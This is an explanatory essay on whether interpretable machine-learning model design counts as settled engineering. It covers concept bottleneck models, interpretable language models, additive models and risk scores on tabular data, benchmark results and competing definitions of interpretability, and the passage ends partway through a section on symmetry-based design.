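# Interpretable model design: settled engineering or open research?

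## What is an interpretable model, and what would it mean for its design to be settled?

Interpretable machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with models whose workings people can follow. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. A training procedure adjusts numbers called parameters until the model's outputs are close to the right ones. Some models, such as a short list of if–then rules for granting a loan, are simple enough to understand by reading them. Neural networks, the models behind image recognition and chatbots, can have billions of parameters, and a person who read them all would learn almost nothing about why the network gave a particular answer.

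Many researchers try to explain such a network after it is trained. Others change how they build and train it so that people can read part of its computation directly. Researchers have recently applied this second approach to large language models, and some who use it now describe it as engineering.

### From input to logits

A neural network takes in a photograph as a list of pixel brightnesses and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear rule to each sum (often replacing negative values with zero) and passes on the results. The list of numbers at any one stage is called a hidden state. The last layer turns the final hidden state into one score, called a logit, for each possible answer, such as each bird species. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts the logits into probabilities that add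 up to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total.

Language models do much the same with text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned list of numbers for each. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, then updates the list at every position, layer by layer, mixing in information from other positions. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the final step as

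ℓ_y = hᵀW_y

where h is the hidden state, W_y is a list of parameters belonging to the candidate token y, and ℓ_y is that token's logit. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If h were (2, −1, 0.5) and the list for "wing" were (1, 0, 2), the logit for "wing" would be 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. If the list for "bank" were (0, 1, 2), its logit would be 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. With only these two words to choose from, the model would give "wing" a probability of about 95 per cent.

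Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but they are hard to read mainly because nothing in the arithmetic ties a particular entry of h to a particular idea. If we rotated h and every W_y together, every entry would change but every logit would stay the same. Concepts therefore tend to lie along directions that span many entries. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a post from a company that builds interpretable language models, describes superposition, in which a network learns more directions than its hidden state has dimensions and packs them into overlapping spaces, so a single entry contributes to many concepts.

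A model can also give correct answers without having orderly internals. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Julius Adebayo (2024), the company's chief executive, describes a transformer that other researchers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. It gave turn-by-turn directions with near-perfect accuracy, but the street map they recovered from it had streets at impossible orientations and flyovers crossing above other roads.

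### Explaining afterwards and building in

A post-hoc explanation starts from a finished network. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the network's hidden states whether, say, a sentence is about politics. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information. But Madsen and colleagues point out that the network may ignore the information even when the probe is perfectly accurate.

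Feature attribution methods mark the parts of an input to which the output is most sensitive, often as a heat map over an image. Adebayo describes a check that replaces the last layer of a trained image classifier with random numbers and then runs the methods again. Popular methods still produced pictures that a person would find plausible, even though part of what the network had learned was gone. Sparse autoencoders, a newer tool, represent a hidden state as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers have used them to find striking entries, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But different random starting points produce different dictionaries, and Madsen and colleagues cite work in which randomised versions did as well as trained ones on some standard tests.

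Madsen and colleagues concede that each post-hoc method can succeed in principle, but they object that ordinary training rewards only prediction, so nothing guarantees that the structure a method looks for exists. They work for a company with an alternative to sell, which is a reason for some care, but the objection is older than the company's product. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues (2021) argued that explaining an opaque model instead of replacing it can make matters worse, because the explanation may mislead or give the model unearned authority. They give the example of a doctor who cannot follow a model's reasoning and so cannot weigh it against other evidence, which turns a computer-aided decision into an automated one.

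An inherently interpretable model is built so that people can read a specified part of its computation without a separate explanation method. Madsen and colleagues, for example, offer a guarantee for particular questions about an output, and explicitly do not claim that people can understand the whole model. Other researchers require more than this, or something different.

The readable part usually consists of concepts. Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable that the model computes with and an operator can change, together with a description in ordinary language of what the variable represents. The concept may be as broad as "sports" or as narrow as "ranked-choice ballot counting", and it may concern style, such as sarcasm or a formal tone. Someone who knows the subject should be able to tell whether it is present in a text. Even when a variable affects the output exactly as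 the arithmetic predicts, it can carry information that its description leaves out (researchers call this leakage).

### The concept bottleneck

The concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, shows the idea in its plainest form. Suppose the task is to name the species of a bird in a photograph. An ordinary network goes from pixels to species through hidden states that no one has labelled. A concept bottleneck model splits the journey in two:

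x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c)

Here x is the photograph. The function φ is a neural network that gives a value to each concept on a fixed list, such as "red breast" or "black cap". The function ψ computes the species from those values alone.

Training needs two kinds of label for each picture, the species and the concepts present. One part of the training objective penalises φ for getting the concepts wrong, and another penalises the whole chain for getting the species wrong. If ψ is linear, each species score is just a weighted sum, and anyone can check it by hand. The following numbers are invented:

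| Concept | Value from φ | Weight for robin | Weight for bullfinch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 0.9 | 3 | 2 |
| Black cap | 0.8 | −3 | 3 |
| White wing bar | 0.1 | −2 | 2 |

The robin scores 2.7 − 2.4 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the bullfinch 1.8 + 2.4 + 0.2 = 4.4, so the model answers "bullfinch". The sums also show why, since most of the gap comes from the black cap. Suppose a birdwatcher looks at the photograph, sees that the "cap" is the shadow of a leaf, and sets that value to zero. This is called an intervention. The robin's score rises to 2.5, the bullfinch's falls to 2.0, and the answer changes to "robin" without any retraining.

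The birdwatcher can see that φ detected a black cap but not how φ detected it from the pixels, because φ is itself an ordinary neural network. If two species differ only by their song or by a marking that nobody listed, a bottleneck that passes on only the listed concepts cannot separate them. Someone also has to supply the concept labels, which is manageable for a few hundred bird features but much more work for everything people write about.

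Later designs loosen the scheme to cope with this. Madsen and colleagues describe a version for generative models, which produce images or text instead of choosing from a list of answers. It adds a channel u of unlabeled units, so the path becomes x → (c, u) → y. This channel carries information that the named concepts miss, and an extra training penalty discourages it from repeating what they already encode. The drawback is that some of what determines the output now passes through units that no one named in advance.

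### The claim that the principles are known

In December 2025 Guide Labs announced that it had scaled this approach to an eight-billion-parameter language model. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) called their work "the first scalable blueprint" for language models with transparent, concept-level foundations. They described interpretability as a "fixed tax", a small constant overhead that preserves the usual gains from scale. The company released the model in February 2026. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to training data.

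Adebayo revised *Interpretable Intelligence* the following month, and the essay now describes models as "engineered, from the ground up" to be understandable. Adebayo writes that, until recently, people widely assumed that no one could build large interpretable models without giving up performance, and that the company's work over the past year has shown this to be false. By August, Guide Labs was describing understanding and steerability as requirements that a developer can specify, optimise in training and measure as models grow. Together, these statements present interpretable model design as a problem whose principles are known and whose remaining work is mostly scaling.

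The technical report that the company's team published that August is more reserved. Madsen and colleagues call their choices "first instantiations, not settled directions". The choices they name are fixing the library of concepts before training, using one of many possible bottleneck designs, attaching concept labels to chunks of text rather than individual words, and ending training with supervised fine-tuning, without the further stages that many chatbots go through. They expect later work to improve substantially on all of these, and they regard the model less as a finished system than as evidence "that this research program is viable".

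The two accounts can be reconciled. Madsen and colleagues are confident that the explanation should be part of what the model is trained to do. They say this approach is not new and name earlier work in which its elements are implicit, but they leave open what form it should take in an actual model. Whether the field still counts as settled depends on what "settled" means, a question engineers have thought about for longer than computer scientists have.

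### A test for "settled"

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, distinguished normal from radical design in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), building on the historian Edward Constant's account of the turbojet. In normal design, the engineer "knows at the outset how the device in question works", knows its customary features, and has good reason to expect that a device built along those lines will do its job. Before the jet, designers of aircraft engines took it for granted that an engine would have pistons and burn petrol in a four-stroke cycle. They put the cylinders in a ring for powerful air-cooled engines and in straight banks for liquid-cooled ones. The work could be very demanding, but the goal was to get more power from less weight and fuel. The pioneers of the turbojet had little such knowledge to guide them. In radical design,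 the arrangement of the device, and sometimes even how it works, is largely unknown, and the aim is to make something that functions well enough to deserve further development.

Vincenti did not think the line between normal and radical design was sharp, and he allowed for middle levels of novelty. He also did not take "normal" to mean routine or static. Piston engines, for example, kept improving for decades. So the fact that interpretable models are still improving, or that they are hard to build, is not evidence against their design being settled.

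Vincenti left no checklist for deciding when a field has reached this stage. But the book sorts what design engineers know into six categories, and Stacey, Eckert and colleagues (2025), in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, set them out with their subdivisions. They also argue that the scheme lacks a place for methods, meaning explicit procedures that engineers can teach and pass on. Between them, the categories and this amendment suggest five criteria:

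1. An agreed requirement. Vincenti's "criteria and specifications" turn a general wish into something a designer can aim at. For interpretable models, builders and users would have to agree on what a person should be able to read, and how accurately.
2. A standard layout. This corresponds to Vincenti's "fundamental design concepts", which include both the operational principle of a device and its normal configuration. Sending predictions through named concepts is an operational principle. Where the bottleneck goes, how many concepts it holds and what may bypass it are questions of configuration.
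3. Rules that predict results. Engineers have theories and tables of data that tell them roughly how a device will perform before they build it. A model builder would want to forecast both capability and interpretability from the planned size and training data.
4. Accepted acceptance tests. A buyer or regulator, and not only the maker, should regard a pass as good evidence. In aerospace, as Stacey and colleagues note, regulators require particular methods for safety-critical systems.
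5. Known failure modes. Engineers have a standard procedure, failure modes and effects analysis, for working out how a design can fail, how likely and how serious each failure is, and how to detect it.

The second criterion is closest to what Vincenti meant by normal design, and it would be odd to call a field settled if it failed this one, even if it met the others. The fifth requires only that designers know what usually goes wrong and look for it, so a field can meet it even if some of its designs fail. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Jackson compares software development with the older branches of engineering and recalls that they have had notorious failures too, including the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows bridge, the Comet 1 crashes caused by metal fatigue, and NASA's loss of *Challenger*.

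The history of aviation suggests that the first criterion could take years to meet, even though everyone wants models to be understandable. Early pilots could tell when an aeroplane handled well, but designers needed more than the pilots' impressions to work from. Before engineers could write general specifications, they had to spend years identifying the variables that mattered, developing instruments and flying techniques to measure them, helping pilots refine their opinions, and comparing those opinions with the measurements across many aircraft. "Interpretable", like "handles well", describes how a machine suits a human being, and there is no obvious reason to expect that specifying it will be quicker.

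All five criteria concern what designers can do reliably. They do not require an explanation of why the design works, and engineers have often succeeded without one. The Davis wing proved valuable in American aircraft although its inventor, David Davis, lacked the theory to say why. Propeller theory was also incomplete, so engineers tested families of propellers, varying their proportions step by step, and designed from the results. Vincenti's list of theoretical tools, as Stacey and colleagues reproduce it, includes assumptions that engineers may know to be wrong but use because they are useful.

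"This is engineering now" and "we understand this scientifically" are therefore separate claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the other. A company could build interpretable models to specification for years without knowing why training arranges concepts as it does. Conversely, the algebra of a linear bottleneck is completely understood, including the exact contribution of each concept to each score, but a designer cannot use it to choose the concepts or to check whether the one labelled "black cap" really represents caps.

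## Where is interpretable design already routine?

The best evidence that interpretable design can become routine comes from tabular data. A hospital database or a bank's loan book has one row per person and one column per variable, such as age, blood pressure or missed payments, and the people who use the data already understand these variables. Researchers have built readable models from such data for decades, and they largely agree on what a readable model looks like.

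### Curves, trees and points

A common design is the generalized additive model, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani set out in a 1990 book:

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ f_j(x_j)

Here y is the outcome, such as whether a patient dies, and E[y] is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is a probability. Each x_j is a variable, and each f_j is a curve, learned from the data, that converts that variable's value into an amount to add. The baseline β0 is the same for everyone. The link function g puts E[y] on a scale where adding makes sense. Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, so for them g is usually the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. A doctor can see how the model uses age by looking at one graph. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

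Some variables matter mainly in combination, so many versions add a few terms f_ij(x_i, x_j) for pairs, which people can read as heat maps. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the modern form. Training starts with a flat curve for each variable. The algorithm fits a very small decision tree to the model's remaining errors using only one variable, then adds a fraction of the tree's output to that variable's curve. It repeats this step for each variable, cycling through the full list many times. Since each of these trees uses a single variable, all the trees for age add up to one curve for age. The algorithm then searches the remaining errors for useful pairs.

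A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, and people can follow it only if it is small. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes the goal as a quantity to minimise:

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

If the penalty λ is 0.01 per rule, an extra rule must remove at least one percentage point of error to be worth adding. Older algorithms pick conditions one at a time and may end up with 200 where five would do. Finding the best small model is a very hard search problem in general, but newer algorithms solve some practical cases within minutes and prove that no better model of that kind exists.

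Point-based risk scores are simpler still, and doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. One that Rudin reproduces estimates the chance that police will arrest someone within three years of release. An algorithm, RiskSLIM, chose both the items and the points from data:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrests above a second, higher threshold | +1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
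| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, scores 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3, a risk of 88.1 per cent. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1, a risk of 50 per cent. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)) converts the score to a risk, so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. This is an additive model in which each curve is a single step. A lawyer could redo the sum on paper or argue that one of the items should not be included.

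### A false lesson about asthma

In the mid-1990s a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that a rule-learning program trained on one of the project's datasets produced a strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

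The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They still rejected the networks because they could not tell what other misleading patterns the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive care, which would have made them look low-risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had the asthma error too, but as a single negative weight that anyone could change.

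Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairs on one of the original datasets, of 14,199 patients and 46 variables. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The additive model reached 0.858. Boosted trees and a random forest, which combine too many trees for anyone to read, reached 0.849 and 0.846, and logistic regression reached 0.843.

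The asthma error was plain in the new model's graphs. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, probably for the same reason, and the original project had missed both. A user can repair such a model by deleting or redrawing a curve. The heart-rate curve also exposed a problem in the data, where 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, the code for "normal or not measured".

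All of this depends on someone finding a curve suspicious. The asthma error was easy to catch because every doctor knows asthma is dangerous, but a wrong curve that looked plausible could well have gone unnoticed. Whether a curve is wrong also depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care that patients actually get. It needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment.

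Size is another complication. In the same 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues built a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms. It was about as accurate as boosted trees (0.783 against 0.784), but they presented the six terms that contributed most to each of three patients' risk rather than the whole model.

### Rudin's argument

Since her 2018 paper on high-stakes decisions, Rudin has argued that opaque models, or black boxes, should be replaced rather than explained. One of her reasons is that an explanation that agreed with the black box everywhere would be a readable replacement for it, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten.

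Another part concerns how people use these systems. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else.

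COMPAS is a slightly awkward example, as Rudin partly concedes. It is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and judging by its documentation, it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. The three rules are good evidence that the secrecy was unnecessary, but weaker evidence that simple models can match complex ones. Rudin relies on experience for the second claim. She writes that when the columns are meaningful and the data is well prepared, there is often no significant difference between complex and simple methods. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent, and the real gains came from reading the results and correcting the data.

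She proposes that regulators forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

### When should a simple model exist?

Rudin's explanation for why an accurate simple model should exist builds on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is within some small margin of the best. If this set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably contains a model that people can understand.

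The "probably" depends on the data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) requires that the outcomes be noisy enough and that a simpler class of models be able to approximate the complex class well. Noise helps because when people with identical records often have different outcomes, no model can predict perfectly, and the fine detail in a complex model adds little accuracy. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that analysts respond to noisy data by choosing simpler families of models. A larger share of the models in such a family then perform about as well as the best one in it. But that best model may still be poor, so the approximation condition is also necessary.

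*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives an exception, when a complicated function determines every label without noise. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when an odd number of three switches are up, and each switch is up or down at random. No single switch or pair of switches carries any information about the lamp, so an additive model with pairwise terms, fitted in the usual way, would learn nothing. A decision tree with eight leaves would be simple and predict the lamp perfectly, but it isn't in the family of models that most people would try first.

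Results on real tables vary just as much. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets by macro F1, a score that counts every class equally and has a maximum of 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.782, a single tree 0.787 and boosted trees 0.815. On another, they scored 0.224, 0.448 and 0.638. An EBM might have closed some of that gap, but the paper did not test one.

### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

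Since Rudin wrote, a new competitor has appeared. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables and then apply to a new one, often without any tuning. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a public leaderboard on which such models now compete with everything else. They chose 51 datasets by hand from 1,053 candidates and rated methods by Elo, the system chess players use. A lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss, and an untuned random forest scores 1,000 by definition. A second measure, improvability, as *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines it, is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, averaged over the datasets. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report from November, lists 99 entries, including these:

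| Method | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |

An EBM should beat CatBoost on about 30 per cent of datasets and Kumo-Tabular on fewer than 2 per cent, according to the Elo formula. Elo ignores the size of each win, so improvability is a better guide to what a user would lose by choosing an EBM. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.90 and the best method cut the shortfall from 1 by 20.6 per cent, the AUC would rise to about 0.92. That gain might matter a great deal to a lender and very little to a clinic. It is hard to maintain in 2026 that readable models match the best opaque ones on tabular data in general.

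Interpretable models still match black-box models on particular problems. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found an AUC of 0.8430 for an explainable boosting machine (EBM), 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for TabICL, a foundation model. These differences are below 0.005, the threshold the study had set in advance for treating a difference as negligible. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a GPU. Heart disease depends on much that a survey cannot record, and the Rashomon argument predicts a tie on noisy problems like this.

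Additive models may also cope better when new data differ from the training data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a model built from smooth functions of single variables and pairs of variables on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. They then removed regions from the training data and tested on those regions. Across 22 datasets, the additive model's R², a score whose maximum is 1, fell by an average of 0.247 less than that of LightGBM, a boosted-tree method. The advantage appeared in 18 of the 22, but two datasets account for about 60 per cent of the total, and without them the average falls to about 0.10. The model also includes every pair of variables, so 50 variables produce 1,225 heat maps, which few people would find readable.

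Readable models therefore have their own trade-off between accuracy and length. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) capped the number of components in a model and tested it on 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial. The capped models' AUC was within 1.4 points (out of 100) of that of tuned boosted trees, and they used 14 to 28 times fewer components. EBMs were slightly more accurate but needed much larger lookup tables.

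Choosing among readable models is still partly trial and error. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) did best at predicting quantities, and measurable features of a dataset, such as how close it was to linear, helped predict which method would win. For choosing between two categories, EBMs were still slightly ahead, but the other methods had no stable order and the forecasts failed. If settled engineering requires rules that predict results, interpretable design is only partly settled even for tabular data. Billa and colleagues also declined to rank the methods by interpretability, because they saw no objective way to compare a tree with an equation.

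### Equally good curves

When many models predict well, a simple one is likely to exist, but the one on the screen is rarely the only candidate. For example, if two blood measurements, a and b, are always equal, and risk rises by one unit for each unit of either, an additive model could set f(a) = a and f(b) = 0, f(a) = 0 and f(b) = b, or f(a) = 3a and f(b) = −2b. All three give every patient the same prediction, but the last makes b look protective, and a doctor who saw only that graph might draw a dangerous conclusion. Real variables rarely match perfectly, but strong correlation has a similar effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a variable and retraining would change the curves of others that correlate with it. Each graph therefore shows exactly how the model calculates risk, but what it shows about the patients is much less certain.

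Rudin considers this freedom an advantage because an expert can choose whichever accurate model makes the most sense, though she notes that not all researchers in the field agree. The curve an expert finds most plausible may also be the one that confirms their existing beliefs.

Rudin herself never described the field as finished. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, she and her colleagues listed ten "grand challenges" in 2021:

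1. Finding optimal sparse trees and other logical models
2. Finding optimal scoring systems
3. Constraining additive models to make them sparser and easier to read
4. Modern case-based reasoning, which classifies by comparison with examples
5. Disentangling neural networks with labelled concepts, so that each unit carries one concept
6. Disentangling them without labels
7. Reducing data to two or three dimensions for display
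8. Building physical or causal knowledge into models
9. Describing the Rashomon set
10. Interpretable reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error

These research areas have no fixed criteria for success, so calling one "met" is a judgement. Sparse trees have come furthest. The software that Billa and colleagues tested finds provably optimal trees when every variable is yes-or-no, although methods that enforce sparsity took much longer to train. In 2018, RiskSLIM could already produce optimal scoring systems from a moderate number of variables, but Rudin wanted methods that could handle problems ten times larger. Additive models have mature software, but users still have to decide how many terms to allow. For the Rashomon set, *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) cites a 2023 method for exploring the good sparse additive models for a dataset, which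 covers one family of models. The other six areas would be hard to call met, including the two on disentangling neural networks, which matter most for language models.

### Pixels and tokens

Additive models work on tables because people do much of the interpreting before training, when they choose the columns. For example, f(blood pressure) is meaningful because someone chose blood pressure as a column. A greyscale photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 columns, one for each pixel, and a curve for the brightness of a single pixel has no useful interpretation. If a bird in the photograph moves slightly to the left, the pixel values change even though the species is the same. Adding terms for pairs of pixels doesn't solve this, since there are about 1.26 billion pairs and a beak involves many pixels at once. On tables, by contrast, *InstaSHAP* (2025) reports that terms with one or two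 variables are often enough.

Tokens are a less extreme case, because a word carries some meaning on its own. But a model that adds up one contribution per word gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same score, and it can't capture how the effect of "not" depends on what follows it.

Rudin accepts that sparsity makes no sense for pixels and that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability. She describes one approach, a network that finds parts of training images to use as prototypes, such as the typical head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It scores a new image by a weighted sum of its similarities to these prototypes, and so far such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from. The sum is as easy to read as a risk score, but a neural network computes the similarities, just as it computes the concept values in a concept bottleneck.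 Both designs have to learn the kind of meaningful features that a table already has as columns.

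## Do researchers agree on what "interpretable" requires?

Statisticians could build readable risk scores without first agreeing on what "readable" means, but anyone who builds an interpretable neural network has to decide what a person must understand about the features it learns and the calculation that uses them. Researchers have proposed many answers over the past ten years, and the most detailed ones conflict even on simple cases.

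### Two early complaints

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many papers called their models interpretable without justifying the claim. Researchers also had different, sometimes conflicting, reasons for wanting interpretability. Lipton distinguished post-hoc explanation from transparency, and divided transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, decomposable if each input and parameter has its own meaning, and algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training procedure behaves. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For instance, the hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms is decomposable, because each term has its own graph, but no doctor could simulate it. Lipton therefore questioned the common claim that linear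 models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, found little consensus on what interpretability is or how to measure it. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a whole class of models interpretable and then searched for the best model in that class. The paper's examples of such classes include gradient boosted trees, which studies of additive models use as the opaque models they compare against. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked whether all models in such a class are equally interpretable. They proposed three levels of testing: real users on real tasks, ordinary people on simplified tasks, and formal measures used in place of human subjects.

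Later surveys did not settle the question. In a 2019 paper also called *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Murdoch and colleagues proposed judging interpretations by how accurately the model predicts, how accurately the interpretation describes the model, and how relevant the interpretation is to a particular audience. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues wrote that review papers had "universally failed" to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. They added that even they found the literature very difficult to follow.

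### Reaching the same answer as the model

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, object that the existing definitions do not tell a designer what to build. One popular definition, for example, calls a model interpretable to the degree that an observer can understand the cause of its decisions. They propose a condition that someone could test. Let m be the model, h a person's own reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's variables into that person's terms. The model is interpretable to that person if, for every input x,

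τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

The left side runs the model and translates its answer. The right side translates the input and lets the person work out the answer. Barbiero and colleagues call this inference equivariance. Their example is a model that looks at pictures of the digits 0 and 1:

| Picture | X₁ | X₂ | Model's output Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A zero in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
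| A one in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we translate X₁ as "one", X₂ as "red" and Y as "even". For the second picture, the model outputs 1, which translates to "even". If we translate the input first, we get "not a one, not red", so a person concludes that the digit is zero and therefore even. The two routes agree for this picture and the other two. But the table doesn't include a red digit one. A model that labeled red ones as even would match all three rows and still be wrong about that case.

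To rule this out, someone has to check every combination of inputs, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. The paper's main theorem describes when there is a shorter way. If the input has D features, a person can verify inference equivariance in fewer than e^D steps if and only if there is a smaller set of K concepts such that:

- the concepts keep the information in the input that matters for the output;
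- once we know the concepts, the original features tell us nothing more about the output;
- the translation of each concept, and of the output, is sound, meaning that it still applies to the same objects.

In the digit example, if we already know that the model ignores colour, we need to check only two cases, "one" and "not one", instead of four. A concept bottleneck gives us this kind of knowledge through its architecture, because the final step receives only the concepts.

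Using concepts reduces the amount of checking, but doesn't make it practical. With K yes-or-no concepts, the proof allows for 2^K cases. Three bird concepts give 8 cases, 20 concepts give 1,048,576, and 100 give about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Guide Labs' library has more than 33,000 concepts, so the number of cases would have over 9,900 digits. The theorem's limit of e^D for D features is also very loose. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, while e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so a person could check every input without using concepts and still stay under the limit.

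Structure inside the model helps more. With a weighted sum, a person can read K weights instead of testing 2^K cases. Barbiero and colleagues also recommend building a large function out of small ones. If a model combined 20 yes-or-no concepts two at a time, it would need 19 small functions with four cases each, or 76 cases. But these counts apply only once the concepts are in place, and the theorem assumes that their translations are sound. For a network that processes photographs, showing that they are sound may be the hardest part.

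Agreement between the two routes doesn't guarantee the labels are right either. Suppose a model has units labelled "nulla" (none) and "unum" (one), and the "unum" unit switches on for zeros. If we translate "unum" as "zero" and "nulla" as "one", the two routes agree even though both labels are backwards. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the designer needs a further way to tie the model's concepts to human ones, such as training on labelled concepts.

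A more basic objection is that the condition compares only answers. If an opaque network and an expert looking at the same photographs both always name the bird correctly, they always agree. Taken literally, the definition makes the network interpretable to the expert, even if the expert knows nothing about how it works.

The same lead author soon accepted a version of this point. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) call the ability to predict a model's output "essential (but not enough)". They also require that the model discard information the task does not need, that its concepts mean what people mean by them, and that its calculation belong to a family the user can reason about.

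They illustrate the last requirement with a model that tends to answer yes when exactly one of two switches, x₁ and x₂, is on. A student who can reason only with weighted sums cannot reproduce the model, because each switch raises the score when the other is off but lowers it when the other is on. A researcher who can also use the term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which equals 1 only when both switches are on, can write the score as x₁ + x₂ − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). This score is 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

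### Deducing a design from premises

Later in 2026, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, tried to turn definition into a design method. They borrow the idea from physics, where theories often start from symmetries, meaning properties that stay the same when something else changes. A designer first describes the user and states what that user needs as a set of premises. The designer then writes the premises as symmetries, turns the symmetries into equations and builds a model that obeys them. In the main example, the user has a fixed vocabulary, a way to judge how far each concept applies, and limited time to think. Such a user needs three things:

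1. Shared meanings. If a change to a picture makes an apple look larger to the user, the model's score for "size" must rise too. The amount doesn't matter, since units are arbitrary.
2. Outputs that depend only on the concepts. If turning the apple upside down changes none of the concepts, it must not change the output.
3. A calculation the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails for any human.

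The equations make these premises measurable. For the second premise, they compare the small input changes that affect the output with those that affect the concepts. Suppose the output changes at a rate of 3 as an apple becomes rounder, and 4 as the background, which affects no concept, becomes darker. The violation is then 4²/(3² + 4²) = 0.64, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

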